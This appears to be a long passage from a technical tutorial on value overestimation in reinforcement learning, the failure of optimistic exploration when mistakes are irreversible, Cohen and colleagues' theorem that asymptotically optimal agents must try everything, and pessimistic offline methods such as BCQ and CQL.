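Van Hasselt and colleagues later adapted the idea to DQN, a neural-network version of Q-learning that had learned to play many Atari games at human level. DQN already keeps an older copy of its network to stabilise training. In their version, Double DQN, the current network chooses the action and the older copy estimates its value. They measured overestimation by comparing the networks' predicted values with the discounted rewards the trained agents went on to collect. DQN overestimated in all 49 games they tested. In Asterix and Wizard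 of Wor, its estimates rose so high that plotting them required a logarithmic scale, and its scores fell as the estimates rose.

Double DQN's estimates were much closer to the truth than DQN's, and it played better overall. On a scale where 0 is random play and 100 percent is a human player, the median score rose from 93.5 to 114.7 percent and the mean from 241.1 to 330.3 percent. When games began from positions that a human expert had reached, the median rose from 47.5 to 88.4 percent. Van Hasselt and colleagues kept the settings that others had tuned for DQN, so the comparison if anything favoured DQN. But the gains were uneven. Double DQN scored more than twice as much as DQN in Road Runner but only half as much in Centipede. In Pong, DQN played optimally despite overestimating slightly.

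### The minimum of several estimates

Robots often choose from a continuous range of actions, such as how much force to apply at a joint. Actor-critic methods handle this by training one network, the actor, to choose the action and another, the critic, to estimate its value. Fujimoto, van Hoof and Meger (2018) showed in *Addressing Function Approximation Error in Actor-Critic Methods* that the actor has much the same effect as the maximum, because it learns to produce actions the critic overrates. The critic then learns from those actions, which can compound the error until bad states appear valuable. The Double DQN remedy helped little because the actor changed so slowly that the current and older networks were nearly identical.

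Their algorithm, TD3, trains two critics and uses the lower of their two values in the update. This can cause underestimation, which Fujimoto and colleagues consider far less harmful than overestimation, because the actor favours overrated actions, spreading their values to earlier states, and avoids underrated ones. Taking the lower value also penalises uncertainty. If two independent estimates of an action worth 0 each have a standard deviation of 3, the lower one averages −1.7; if the standard deviation is 0.3, it averages −0.17. *A Tutorial* (2025) therefore classes the technique as a practical form of pessimism.

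Fujimoto and colleagues acknowledge that the two critics are not fully independent, because they learn from the same stored experience and towards the same targets. If both extrapolate to the same wrong value for an untested action, taking the minimum does not help.

Lan, Pan and colleagues (2020), in *Maxmin Q-learning*, turned the number of estimates into a setting. Their agent keeps N estimates of each action, takes the lowest, and then picks the action for which this lowest value is highest. Under the assumptions of Thrun and Schwartz, the average bias with M actions and errors of up to τ is

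$$\gamma\,\tau\,\Big[1 - 2\prod_{k=1}^{M}\frac{k}{k + 1/N}\Big]$$

With one estimate, this reduces to the 1993 formula. For five actions, τ = 1 and γ = 0.9, the bias is 0.60 with one estimate, 0.24 with two, almost exactly zero with three and −0.16 with four, and it approaches −0.9 with very many. The right number of estimates depends on how many actions there are, and the formula doesn't account for each estimate becoming noisier when the agent divides its data among more of them.

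The Maxmin agent also chooses by the minimum of its estimates, so it is less easily drawn to untested actions. With two independent estimates, each as noisy as in the earlier example, a worthless action looks better than 5 only if both estimates exceed 5. The chance that at least one of ten worthless actions looks that good falls from 39 to about 2 percent, and for 100 actions it falls from 99 to about 20 percent.

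### When the remedy goes too far

*On the Estimation Bias in Double Q-Learning* (Ren, Zhu and colleagues, 2021) shows that underestimation can also trap an agent in bad behaviour. In its two-state example, the agent can stay in the first state and receive 1.1 per step, or move to the second and receive 1 per step forever. With γ = 0.99, staying is worth 110 and leaving 100, a difference much larger than the estimation errors, which are at most 1. But if the agent currently values the first state at about 100.2, staying appears to be worth only about 0.3 more than leaving, and the errors often hide the difference. The agent then ranks staying first only 62 percent of the time. Double Q-learning correctly values this mixture of choices at about 100.2, which matches the agent's starting estimate, so the underestimate persists.

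Wagenbach and Sabatelli (2022), in *Factors of Influence of the Overestimation Bias of Q-Learning*, measured overestimation and underestimation in small tasks. In CartPole, where the agent balances a pole on a cart and the correct value of the starting state was about 181, deep Q-learning overestimated it by 1,459 and the double version underestimated it by 132. In blackjack, the underestimating agents played more defensively, refusing another card when they should have taken one, and won less. In CartPole, lowering γ from 0.999 to 0.97 almost eliminated the overestimation, without a second estimate. This works when the distant future hardly matters to the choice of action, but a lower γ also gives less weight to delayed harm.

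More recent work finds that the older remedies leave a good deal of overestimation. In *Deep Double Q-learning*, Nagarajan, White and Machado (2025) tested Double DQN on 57 Atari games and found that it still overestimated in all but one, because the older copy of the network remains too similar to the current one. Their algorithm, DDQL, trains two sets of Q-values that learn from each other but share most of one network. It overestimated less than Double DQN in 42 games and scored higher in 47.

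Nagarajan and colleagues then separated the two estimates further by using entirely separate networks. The agent often underestimated values, and its overall advantage over Double DQN shrank from 31 to 23 percent. When they also split the stored experience into two sets, overestimation fell again, but performance on a subset of the games became much worse. The changes that make the estimates more independent also make the networks harder to train.

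Papers from 2026 disagree about how much to correct for overestimation, partly because they study different tasks. In *Distributional value gradients for stochastic environments* (2026), removing the safeguard against overestimation made performance substantially worse. *Temporal Difference Learning with Constrained Initial Representations* (2026) instead replaces the minimum of two critics with a mixture of their minimum and maximum, because the minimum can cause excessive caution. *Revisiting Overestimation Bias Problem of Q-learning* (2026) finds that, on problems with many actions, double Q-learning and a variant with more estimates underestimate values, while the other established methods it compares overestimate them. According to theoretical work cited in *Collaborative Weighting with Pessimistic Critic for Mitigating Overestimation in Off-Policy Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a controlled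 amount of overestimation can help in some environments.

### Accidental and deliberate optimism

Lan and colleagues give an example in which overestimation helps or hurts depending on the rewards. An agent chooses between a safe option worth 0 and a state with eight actions whose rewards are very noisy. When those rewards average 0.1, ordinary Q-learning finds the best policy fastest, because overestimation makes the agent explore the noisy state. When they average −0.1, overestimation makes the agent waste time there, and double Q-learning is fastest.

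Overestimation resembles deliberate optimism, but van Hasselt and colleagues warn against confusing the two. An exploration bonus goes to actions whose value is uncertain, whereas overestimation, which they describe as "overoptimism in the face of apparent certainty", appears only after the agent has updated its values. The agent has no record that the high estimate reflects a lack of data.

The guarantees for deliberate optimism also do not apply to accidental overestimation. They require that the agent not underrate any action, but estimation errors go in both directions. The agent tries the actions it happens to overrate and ignores those it happens to underrate, which may include the best one. So overestimation is a poor substitute for planned exploration. DQN overestimated in Montezuma's Revenge, as it did everywhere else, and scored 0. Agents with the RND bonus did well there, though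 the two experiments differed in many other ways.

A designer can choose the size of a bonus and make it shrink with each trial, but doesn't choose the size of an estimation error. Nagarajan and colleagues found that the error depends on how much of the network the two estimates share, on the training data and on how often the network learns from each experience. The error also doesn't reliably shrink where data are missing. Fujimoto and colleagues point out that each training step reduces it only on a small batch of experiences, with no guarantee about the rest. Van Hasselt and colleagues fitted curves to the exact values of ten actions at a few states. At almost every state, the highest of the ten curves was too high. More flexible curves passed through every known point but strayed further in between, which made the overestimation worse. A larger network can therefore fit the agent's experience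 better and still overestimate values outside it.

An agent that can't make new trials, as in offline reinforcement learning, never discovers such an error. A related problem arises when developers train a language model to maximise the score of a learned reward model, since training favours the outputs that the reward model scores too highly. To counter overestimation, Thrun and Schwartz suggested in 1993 making the function approximator predict low values wherever data are sparse, for instance by adding artificial training examples with low values.

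An agent that can make new trials corrects an overestimate by taking the action. In the example with 100 untested actions, about five look better than the known one. If a single trial reveals an action's true value, the agent tries these five or so, finds that they are worthless and goes back to the action worth 5. This is acceptable when mistakes do little harm. But if one untested action in twenty is fatal, and the agent's estimates for the fatal ones look just like the others, the probability that it overrates at least one of them enough to try it is about 21 percent. Taking that action would reveal the error, but the agent would not survive to correct its behavior.

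## Why the case for optimism fails when a mistake is final

An optimistic agent relies on experience to correct its estimates. This works well if a bad result does limited harm and the agent can learn from it, go back, and use what it learned. The argument that optimism limits regret depends on all of these conditions.

In a trap the agent can't go back, and this undermines the other premises too. An agent stuck with a worthless lever has learned that it chose wrongly, but it will never face a choice in which that knowledge helps. If the action destroys the agent, only an observer can learn from it. The total loss also no longer has a limit. With rewards between 0 and 1, the agent can lose at most 1 per step, but it loses reward on every later step. If it trades the known lever, which yields 0.5, for one that yields nothing, it has lost 500 after a thousand steps.

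### What a single pull is worth

An agent that weighs the good case against the bad one can calculate whether the second lever is worth a try. Suppose one pull reveals which version it is, and let p be the probability of the good version. The known lever is worth 5 and the good version of the second lever 10. If the agent can return after a bad pull, that pull gives it 0 and the rest of its future is worth 0.9 × 5 = 4.5. Trying the lever is then better than staying when

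$$10p + 4.5(1-p) > 5$$

which holds for any p above 1/11, or about 9 percent. The agent risks 0.5 for the chance to gain 5.

If the choice is final, the bad version is worth 0, the condition becomes 10p > 5, and the threshold rises to 1/2. If the bad version is instead worth −1,000, p must exceed about 99.5 percent.

| If the second lever is bad, the agent … | Value of the bad case | Chance of the good version needed | Optimistic value |
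|---|---|---|---|
| loses one step and goes back | 4.5 | 9.1% | 10 |
| receives nothing ever again | 0 | 50% | 10 |
| loses 1,000 and goes back | −995.5 | 99.5% | 10 |
| loses 1,000 and cannot go back | −1,000 | 99.5% | 10 |

An optimistic agent pulls the lever in all four cases. It values the lever at 10 as long as the evidence doesn't rule out the good version, so a chance of one in a million is enough.

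When the loss is 1,000, the agent's ability to go back hardly matters, because it is worth only 4.5. The case for optimism therefore fails if the loss is large enough, even without a trap.

The discount factor γ affects the threshold only when the choice is reversible. If the agent can go back after losing one step, the threshold is (1 − γ)/(2 − γ), which is about 1 percent for γ = 0.99 and 0.1 percent for γ = 0.999. A patient agent that can undo its mistakes should therefore try almost anything, much as an optimist does. Theorists who study long-run performance in such environments can recommend optimism with little loss in performance. If a mistake leaves the agent stuck with nothing, the threshold is 1/2 for every γ, so patience does not justify optimism.

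### Heaven or Hell

These thresholds are useful only to an agent that has some idea of p. The agent has no idea of p in the "Heaven or Hell" problem, where one of two indistinguishable actions leads to high reward forever and the other to low reward forever. Plaut and colleagues use the problem to explain why learning without further assumptions is hopeless. They argue that an unexplored action could lead to paradise or disaster, so the agent can neither neglect it nor risk trying it.

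No learner can guarantee better than even odds of picking the right action. If a learner picks the right action 70 percent of the time, it would pick the wrong one 70 percent of the time if the two actions' outcomes were swapped, because it has the same information in both cases. Pessimism doesn't help, because both actions have the same worst case.

With the known lever as a third option, pessimism guarantees 0.5 per step, but not high reward. Suppose the choice of the second lever is final, and the agent pulls the known lever for t of m steps before it switches. If the second lever is good, the agent should have switched at once, and its regret is 0.5t. If it is bad, the agent should never have switched, and its regret is 0.5(m − t). The two regrets add up to 0.5m. The same is true if the agent never switches, since its regret is then 0.5m in the good case and 0 in the bad one. So every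 agent, whether optimistic, pessimistic or random, has a regret of at least 0.25m in one of the two cases. That regret grows in proportion to time, so no rule for exploring can guarantee that the agent learns the task.

The two failures cause equal regret only because of the numbers in this example. If the bad version gives a reward of −100 per step instead of 0, the optimist's regret in the bad case rises to 100.5 per step, while the pessimist's regret in the good case is still 0.5. Pessimism can therefore limit the size of the loss, though it can't prevent loss in every case.

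The result also holds beyond the lever example. Leike, Lattimore and colleagues (2017), in *On Thompson Sampling and Asymptotic Optimality*, note that worst-case regret in general environments grows in proportion to time because the agent can get caught in a trap. An earlier paper, *Self-Optimizing and Pareto-Optimal Policies in General Environments based on Bayes-Mixtures*, calls a policy self-optimizing if its average reward approaches the best possible in every environment in a given class. Such a policy exists for the class of ergodic Markov decision processes, but not for every class.

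### How theorists remove the problem

The most common way to obtain a guarantee is to assume away irreversible mistakes. Plaut and colleagues list three forms of this assumption: the agent can get from any state to any other, someone resets it periodically, or the measure of performance ignores the damage from earlier mistakes.

The first form is the ergodicity assumption. (Many papers call such environments "communicating".) It turns a disaster into a detour whose length is at most the diameter D, the quantity that appears in the regret bound for UCRL2. Detours still cost something. According to *Provably Efficient Exploration in Reward Machines with Low Regret* (2024), Jaksch and colleagues proved that no algorithm can guarantee regret below the order of

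$$\sqrt{DSAT}$$

in a communicating environment with S states and A actions over T steps. If the way back becomes a hundred times as long, this minimum becomes ten times as large. However large it gets, it still grows more slowly than time, so the agent can eventually make up for any mistake. Theorists continue to work in this setting. *The regret lower bound for communicating Markov Decision Processes* (2025) derives a new limit on how little regret is possible there, from the principle that a learner must gather information to reject alternative models of its environment.

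Some theorists assume only that environments are recoverable, meaning that an agent can make up for bad behaviour by switching to the best policy. *On the Possibility of Learning in Reactive Environments with Arbitrary Dependence* (2008) shows that this is enough for a weakened version of the self-optimizing property. Leike and colleagues prove a stronger result for Thompson sampling, in which the agent repeatedly draws an environment at random according to its current beliefs and follows the best policy for that environment for a while. If the environment is recoverable and the discounting satisfies suitable assumptions, the agent's regret grows more slowly than time. They call recoverability necessary for such a result.

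Resets limit the loss more simply. Suppose the second lever is bad and final, but each episode lasts only ten steps. An agent that pulls it at the start of the first episode loses 5, then avoids it in the next 999 episodes. Without resets, the agent would lose 5,000 from the same pull over the same 10,000 steps.

The third form leaves the environment unchanged and compares the agent with the reference policy only in the states the agent reaches. In the lever example, this measure assigns a loss of 5 to the final pull, the difference between the values of the two levers. It assigns no loss after that, because no policy could do better from inside the trap.

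An engineer can check whether a simulator resets or whether a robot can get back to its charger, and in many settings the answer is yes. But being wrong has severe consequences. Cohen and colleagues compare the ergodicity assumption with the common assumption that noise follows a bell curve. An algorithm designed for bell-curve noise often does only slightly worse on real noise, but one designed for an ergodic environment may fail catastrophically in a real one because it ignores the possibility of such failure.

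### An optimist that is optimal inside a trap

If we measure performance from the agent's current position, we can prove that optimism works even where there are traps. Sunehag and Hutter (2012), in *Optimistic Agents are Asymptotically Optimal*, begin with a finite list of candidate environments that includes the true one, and assume at first that none involves chance. The agent picks the candidate in which it could earn the most reward from its current position and follows the best policy for that candidate. When an observation or reward contradicts that candidate, the agent removes every candidate that doesn't fit the evidence and picks again.

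Each contradiction removes at least one candidate, so there can be only finitely many contradictions. After the last one, the agent receives exactly the rewards that its candidate predicts. That candidate had the highest value on a list that still includes the true environment, so even if the candidate is false, the agent earns at least as much from then on as the best policy could.

Sunehag and Hutter also limit the number of steps on which the agent's policy is worth less than the best one by more than ε. For a list of N candidates, it is at most

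$$\frac{N}{1-\gamma}\,\ln\frac{1}{\varepsilon(1-\gamma)}$$

With two candidates, γ = 0.9 and ε = 0.1, this comes to 92 steps.

The agent does much better than that when the second lever is bad and the choice is final. It picks the candidate in which the lever is good, pulls it, receives 0 and rules that candidate out. In the remaining candidate, no action makes any difference, so the agent is suboptimal on only one step and acts optimally from then on. It therefore satisfies the theorem, which needs no ergodicity assumption, even though it earns nothing.

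Sunehag and Hutter extend the result to environments that involve chance, where the agent drops a candidate once the agent's history is much less probable under that candidate than under another. Their later paper, *Rationality, optimism and guarantees in general reinforcement learning*, develops axioms of rational choice that allow for optimism, which they consider important for systematic exploration.

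The danger this optimistic agent poses depends on its list of candidate environments. If the outlet destroys the robot in all of them, even the most optimistic robot leaves the outlet alone. R-MAX in effect starts with a list of every possible environment.

### An agent that has to try everything

Lattimore and Hutter (2011), in *Asymptotically Optimal Agents*, consider a much longer list, containing every environment that a computer program could simulate. They define two versions of asymptotic optimality. An agent is strongly asymptotically optimal if, in every environment on the list, the gap between the value of its policy and the best possible value from its current position shrinks to zero. It is weakly asymptotically optimal if the average of this gap over time shrinks to zero, so it can still make infinitely many bad mistakes if they become rare enough. Under both definitions, an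 agent stuck in a trap still counts as optimal, which Lattimore and Hutter think may be unavoidable for learning in environments with traps.

They also prove that, with any discounting a program can compute, no agent with a fixed, non-random policy can be strongly optimal. Suppose that in one environment the action "up" always gives a reward of 0.5 and "down" always gives 0. A strongly optimal agent must eventually stop making long runs of "down" there. (With γ = 0.9, three in a row count as long, because they carry 27 percent of the total weight.) A second environment is identical up to that point, but one more long run of "down" unlocks a reward of 1 for every "down" that follows. The agent's observations are the same in both environments, so it behaves the same way and never finds the better reward. An agent that acts partly at random can avoid this by making long runs of "down" ever more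 rarely but never stopping entirely. Cohen and colleagues describe a strongly optimal agent of this kind, called Inq.

Cohen and colleagues ask what happens to an agent that has such a guarantee. Their list also includes environments that involve chance, provided a program can calculate the probabilities. The agent interacts with its environment continuously, without resets. They scale values so that receiving the maximum reward at every step forever has a total value of 1.

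Cohen and colleagues' theorem relies on what they call the No Heaven assumption, that nothing the agent can do in the true environment makes its value approach 1. The agent may still receive the maximum reward infinitely often, but not nearly all the time. Without this assumption, an agent could receive near-maximal reward forever and have no reason to look for anything better. The result holds even without the assumption for all the asymptotically optimal agents they know of, because those agents explore so much.

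The central step is the "Try Everything" lemma. If a situation that a strongly optimal agent can recognise keeps recurring, then with probability 1 the agent will respond to it infinitely often with each course of action that a program could describe, following that course for any given number of steps in a row.

Suppose an agent has pressed a certain button ten times, always with bad results, and never presses it again. The proof again uses a second computable environment. It matches the true one until the eleventh press, which brings maximal reward forever. Since the agent never makes that press, it has the same experiences and behaves the same way in both environments. In the second, it could obtain a value of 1 at any time by pressing the button, but by the No Heaven assumption its actual value stays below 1 and doesn't converge to 1. So the agent is not asymptotically optimal in the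 second environment, which contradicts the guarantee. The same argument works for any finite number of presses, however bad the results.

The theorem follows quickly. Cohen and colleagues call an event accessible if some recognisable situation keeps recurring from which a particular course of action would bring the event about with at least some fixed probability ε. By the lemma, the agent takes that course of action again and again. After n separate attempts, the probability that the event still hasn't happened is at most

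$$(1-\varepsilon)^n$$

If each attempt has a chance ε = 1 percent of causing an event, the chance that the event has not happened is 37 percent after a hundred attempts and about one in 23,000 after a thousand. So, with probability 1, every event either happens or stops being accessible. If the event is the agent's own destruction, the agent is either destroyed or loses the ability to destroy itself. Cohen and colleagues describe the second outcome as incapacitation, since an advanced agent in the real world could hardly lose that ability without losing many others.

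As a child, one of them wondered whether he could fly if he jumped from high enough, and it bothered him that he might be missing out by not trying. An asymptotically optimal agent in his place would have had to jump to find out.

The proof does not require the agent to be optimistic. It also applies to Inq, which explores according to how much information it expects to gain, and to Thompson sampling. An agent that must not overlook any possible improvement has to keep testing for one, whatever method it uses. Leike and colleagues had stated the dilemma informally in 2017: "either the agent gets caught in a trap or it is not asymptotically optimal."

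### How much the theorem proves

The theorem concerns an infinite lifetime and doesn't establish when the agent would be destroyed. An agent that explores less and less often might survive for longer than matters in practice. Even a large ε doesn't determine the timing, because the lemma doesn't limit how long the agent may wait between attempts.

Incapacitation also need not harm the agent. Cohen and colleagues concede that the word does not suit a chess program, which has no way of destroying itself. If a caretaker covers all the outlets in the office, that danger is no longer accessible, and the robot can mop as well as before. Their claim that incapacitation would be a serious loss assumes that the agent has wide powers in a world full of dangers. That assumption seems reasonable, but it isn't part of the proof.

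Weakly optimal agents have to try everything only in situations that make up more than some fixed fraction of all steps over the long run. Suppose the only chance to enter a minefield comes at steps 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 and so on. A strongly optimal agent must eventually enter, because the chance comes infinitely often. A weakly optimal agent may decline every time, because the share of steps that offer the chance shrinks toward zero.

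The proof depends most of all on how broad the class of environments is. The agent must take seriously an environment where pressing a button is bad ten times but brings eternal reward on the eleventh press. The theorem doesn't apply if the designer is willing to rule out such environments. Most practical systems also have no guarantee of asymptotic optimality, so the theorem doesn't directly predict what they will do. It is mainly a reason not to adopt asymptotic optimality as a goal for agents in dangerous environments.

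### Whether a capable agent could foresee the disaster

People learn a great deal without trying everything. One commenter on *Curiosity Killed the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, a forum post in which Cohen presents the paper, objected that the theorem covers universes in which the laws of physics change tomorrow, whereas he knows that they won't. He tries new foods and meets new people, but he can predict roughly what will happen from his general knowledge. On this view, the danger comes from ignorance, and a sufficiently capable agent would recognise a fatal action without trying it.

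The objection succeeds against the theorem taken literally. Someone who orders an unfamiliar dish doesn't know whether he will like it, but he is quite sure that it won't poison him. An agent that is similarly sure an action won't be catastrophic can try it to learn how good it is, and some methods try to explore this way by limiting the agent to actions it can recover from. Cohen replied that the commenter could be at most pretty sure that the laws of physics will hold, and that an agent with more realistic kinds of uncertainty must still choose between giving up knowledge and risking destruction.

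Knowledge also protects an agent only if the agent's decision rule uses it. Suppose a capable agent is 99 percent confident that the second lever is a trap. If it weighs both cases, it values that lever at 0.01 × 10 = 0.1 and stays with the known lever. An optimist still values the second lever at 10, because the good version remains possible. Better predictions protect the optimist only when they rule out the good version, which limited evidence rarely does.

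When outcomes are severe, even an agent that weighs both cases needs very accurate predictions. If the bad version is worth −1,000 and the agent is 99 percent sure that the lever is good, pulling it is worth 9.9 − 10 = −0.1 on average, well below the 5 the agent could have had by not pulling. If the agent is 99.9 percent sure when it should be 99 percent sure, it pulls the lever. Such errors are most likely with untested actions. Plaut and colleagues expect that sufficiently general agents will inevitably meet novel situations after deployment, and note that models often behave unpredictably in unfamiliar ones.

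Cohen and colleagues chose a very broad class of environments partly to answer this objection. If they had proved their result only for small, fully observable environments, one could expect the difficulty to fade as AI improves, as crashes of self-driving cars might. They conclude that the problem is fundamental. That seems too strong, since the eleventh press can lead to paradise only because the class is so broad. Competent agents can avoid many particular dangers, and more as they improve, but they can't know what a truly unfamiliar action will do, so they still need a rule for acting without that knowledge.

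### Whether low regret already includes safety

Another objection is that safe exploration needs no theory of its own. If some outcomes are bad enough to dominate total regret, an agent with low regret must avoid them, so designers who want safety should look for algorithms with low regret.

This is true when the agent gets no resets and is compared with a good policy that starts from the same position. But the lever example shows that no algorithm can keep regret low in every such environment without outside help or prior knowledge. Cohen and colleagues say it is well known that agents designed for low regret in ergodic environments fall into traps in environments that have them.

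Even where the guarantee holds, it may permit disasters, because it usually concerns only the average loss per step. A single disaster with a loss of a million adds only 0.001 to the average over a billion steps, so the guarantee can still hold if the agent is able to carry on and doesn't repeat the disaster. The initial period matters a good deal to someone who owns a surgical robot, but, as Leike and colleagues point out, any finite initial period is irrelevant to both asymptotic optimality and regret of this kind.

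A bound on total regret over a realistic number of steps would be more useful, if it were small enough to rule out even one disaster. Leike and colleagues consider finite guarantees ideal, but think they are probably impossible in their general setting without additional assumptions. Plaut and colleagues add a mentor, which makes low regret possible in environments with traps. Cohen and colleagues propose an agent called Mentee that leaves all exploration to a mentor.

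### A Bayesian agent that stops exploring

An agent can also give up the guarantee and weigh the possibilities. A Bayesian agent starts with a probability for each candidate environment (its prior), updates these probabilities as evidence comes in, and chooses the policy with the highest expected value. Cohen and colleagues give an example that resembles the two levers. One action always gives a reward of 0.5. The other gives 0 until some unknown step i and 1 from then on, or else it gives 0 forever. The agent assigns probability 1/2 to "forever" and probability 1/(2(i + 1)(i + 2)) to each starting step i, counting from 0, so the probability that the second action gives 1 from the beginning is 1/4. If the agent tries that action and gets 0, it loses the 0.5 it would have received on that step and can go back to the first action.

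With γ = 0.9, and values scaled so that the maximum is 1, always taking the known action is worth 0.5. Trying the other one once, at step 0, and keeping to it only if it pays, is worth

$$\tfrac14 \cdot 1 + \tfrac34 \cdot 0.9 \cdot 0.5 = 0.5875$$

So the agent should explore early on. This agrees with the threshold for reversible choices, since 1/4 is well above 1/11.

Suppose the agent tries the action at step 100 and receives 0. This rules out every starting step up to 100, and the probability that the action will ever pay falls to 1/103. Another try is now worth at most (102/103) × 0.45 + 1/103, or about 0.455, so the agent goes back to the known action and never tries the other again. By the same calculation, a failed try as early as step 8 is enough to end its exploration.

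At every step, the evidence leaves open that the action will start yielding reward right now, so an optimist would take it every time. If the action never yields reward, the optimist gets no reward forever. Sunehag and Hutter's guarantee for finite lists of candidates doesn't apply, because this list is infinite. A pessimist assumes that the action never yields reward, so it never tries it. The Bayesian agent tries the action while the chance of reward is good and stops when it isn't.

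An agent may stop exploring too soon. If the action starts to yield reward at step 200, an agent that stopped trying it after step 100 misses half of the available reward for the rest of its life. Such an agent is not asymptotically optimal, so the theorem doesn't apply to it. Cohen and colleagues consider this behaviour reasonable, since further exploration may not be worth the risk.

The Bayesian agent also considers whether it can go back. If the first try were final, so that the agent had to keep whatever reward the action gave at step 0, trying would be worth only 0.25, and the agent would decline. An optimist would take the gamble either way.

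A Bayesian agent's caution depends on its prior. If this agent had assigned only a 5 percent probability to the action ever yielding a reward, it would never have tried it, and some priors stop an agent from exploring at all. Cohen writes in *Curiosity Killed the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* that almost every policy is the best one under some prior. He thinks a Bayesian agent balances learning and safety better than an asymptotically optimal one, but sees no guarantee that the balance will be right.

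## Pessimism in offline learning

An agent that learns from a fixed dataset can't test its value estimates by acting, so an overestimate shows up only once the agent is deployed. Offline methods are therefore usually pessimistic about out-of-distribution actions, which appear rarely or never in the data for a given state.

### Extrapolation error

Suppose the agent from the lever example has a long record that contains only pulls of the first lever, and its table starts at 10 for the second. Every recorded pull gave 0.5 and led back to the same choice, so Bellman's equation sets the first lever's value to 0.5 + 0.9 × 10 = 9.5. That value is correct only if the second lever is good. If the second lever is bad, the first is worth 5, but nothing in the records can change the 10, so the agent will pull the second lever once it is in use. If the designer had entered 0 instead, the agent would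 have kept to the first.

Fujimoto, Meger and Precup (2018), in *Off-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning without Exploration*, proved a general version of this. Q-learning on fixed records finds the best policy for a fictitious environment in which every unrecorded action ends the process and gives a reward equal to that action's initial value estimate. R-MAX starts with a similar fiction but replaces it with observations as they come in.

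If a neural network estimates the values, its estimate for an unrecorded action can be arbitrarily wrong when the records contain nothing similar. Fujimoto and colleagues call this extrapolation error. The estimates can be too high or too low, but the maximum in Bellman's equation selects the ones that are too high (the maximization bias again), and the agent then uses them to update its estimates for actions with plenty of data.

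The network can also be wrong about recorded actions. A few records are a poor guide to an action's results, especially if accidents are rare. Training also gives the most weight to whatever is most common in the records, so the network may be inaccurate for the actions that the new policy takes most often.

Fujimoto and colleagues demonstrated the problem with Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot, and DDPG, an actor-critic method that was then widely used. They trained DDPG agents on three sets of records without letting them act:

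- a million steps from another agent's whole training run, with a lot of random noise in its actions, to cover many situations
- the experience of an agent that was learning at the same time, so that both agents trained on identical data
- a million steps from an expert agent that had finished training

In all three cases the offline agent did much worse than the agent that had produced the data. The second experiment is the most informative because both agents used the same algorithm and the same data, but only one could act on its own estimates and see the results. The offline agent still did much worse in every trial. When trained on the expert's data, the offline agent soon moved away from the expert's actions towards others whose value it overestimated. Its value estimates diverged, and it failed to learn the task.

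### Allowing only actions that the records support

As a remedy, Fujimoto and colleagues propose batch-constrained Q-learning (BCQ), in which the agent chooses only among actions that resemble recorded ones. When the values are stored in a table, the only change to Bellman's equation is that the maximum is taken over the actions recorded in the next state instead of all possible actions. In the lever example, only the first lever remains, and its estimate settles at 5, which is the correct value for an agent that never pulls the other lever.

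The records of a robot that can apply any amount of force will hardly ever contain exactly the same action twice. BCQ therefore trains a model to generate actions like those recorded in similar states. The model proposes n candidates, another network adjusts each of them by at most Φ, and the agent takes the candidate with the highest Q-value. The agent imitates the records when n is 1 and Φ is 0, and approaches ordinary Q-learning as n and Φ become very large. BCQ also trains two critics and gives more weight to the lower of their values, which steers the agent away from actions that lead to unfamiliar states.

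If the environment is deterministic and the records consist of complete sequences of steps, the tabular version of BCQ does at least as well as the policy that produced the records, from any recorded state. Determinism matters because a single record is then enough to know an action's immediate result in that state. If an action instead causes an accident once in a thousand tries, one uneventful record is still enough for BCQ to allow it.

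In the experiments, BCQ was the only algorithm that matched or outperformed the source of the data in every task. In one task, Fujimoto and colleagues corrupted an expert's data by replacing 30 percent of the actions with random ones and adding noise to the rest. BCQ did much better than the corrupted demonstrations, while imitation did poorly. Imitation outperformed BCQ only when the expert's data were clean. A year later, however, *Benchmarking Batch Deep Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (2019) reported that with data from a single policy, even methods designed for fixed datasets failed to outperform that policy.

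### Lowering the values of unfamiliar actions

BCQ leaves the network's inflated values in place and keeps the agent from acting on them. Kumar, Zhou and colleagues (2020), in *Conservative Q-Learning for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, change the values themselves. Their method, conservative Q-learning (CQL), trains the network to minimise

$$\alpha\Big(\mathbb{E}_{s\sim D,\,a\sim\mu}[Q(s,a)]-\mathbb{E}_{s\sim D,\,a\sim\pi_\beta}[Q(s,a)]\Big)+\tfrac12\,\mathbb{E}_{(s,a)\sim D}\Big[\big(Q(s,a)-y(s,a)\big)^2\Big]$$

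D is the set of records, and y(s,a) is the value that Bellman's equation implies for action a in state s. π_β(a|s) is the share of the records for state s in which the action is a. The designer chooses μ, the probabilities of the actions in each state, to favour actions with high current estimates. The usual squared term on the right pulls each estimate towards y. The term in brackets lowers the estimates for actions that μ favours and raises them for actions common in the records, and α sets its strength.

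For a table, we can work out the effect exactly. The part of the loss that involves one action in one state is, apart from a common factor,

$$\alpha\mu Q-\alpha\pi_\beta Q+\tfrac12\,\pi_\beta\,(Q-y)^2$$

At the minimum, the derivative with respect to Q is zero:

$$\alpha(\mu-\pi_\beta)+\pi_\beta(Q-y)=0 \quad\text{and so}\quad Q=y-\alpha\Big(\frac{\mu}{\pi_\beta}-1\Big)$$

So CQL subtracts a penalty of α(μ/π_β − 1) from the value it would otherwise assign. Suppose a state has two actions, one making up 5 percent of its records and the other 95 percent, with μ = 0.5 for each and α = 0.5. The rare action's penalty is 0.5 × (0.5/0.05 − 1) = 4.5. The common action's is 0.5 × (0.5/0.95 − 1), or about −0.24, a small bonus. If Bellman's equation implies 8 for the rare action and 5 for the common one, CQL's estimates are 3.5 and 5.24, and the agent prefers the common action.

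Because of such bonuses, CQL can overrate individual actions. Kumar and colleagues prove that it doesn't overrate the policy as a whole, provided that μ matches the policy and α is large enough to outweigh the errors from limited data. They show that a policy's average penalty at a state can't be negative and is zero only if the policy takes every action exactly as often as it appears in the records. At this state, a policy that takes each of the two actions half the time has an average penalty of 2.13. Penalties also carry over to earlier states, so if the agent faces the same choice at every step, with γ = 0.9, they add up to about 21.

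For an action that isn't in the records, π_β is zero and the formula divides by zero. Kumar and colleagues assume in their derivation that every action appears in the records. Without a squared term to stop it, the value of an unrecorded action stored in a table would fall without limit unless the designer set a floor. In a network, that value depends on the same weights as the values of recorded actions, which tends to limit the fall.

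In the version that Kumar and colleagues use most, μ is proportional to e^Q, so an action whose estimate is 2 higher than another's gets about seven times the weight. The penalty is therefore largest for unfamiliar actions that taking the maximum would have selected.

Changing the value estimates has an advantage over only restricting the choice of actions. Kumar and colleagues compared CQL with BEAR, a method that keeps the policy close to the recorded data, using data from an expert Hopper agent. BEAR's network came to assign a higher value to the best of several random actions than to the expert's action. This gap grew, and the policy eventually got worse. CQL's network generally assigned higher values to the expert's actions.

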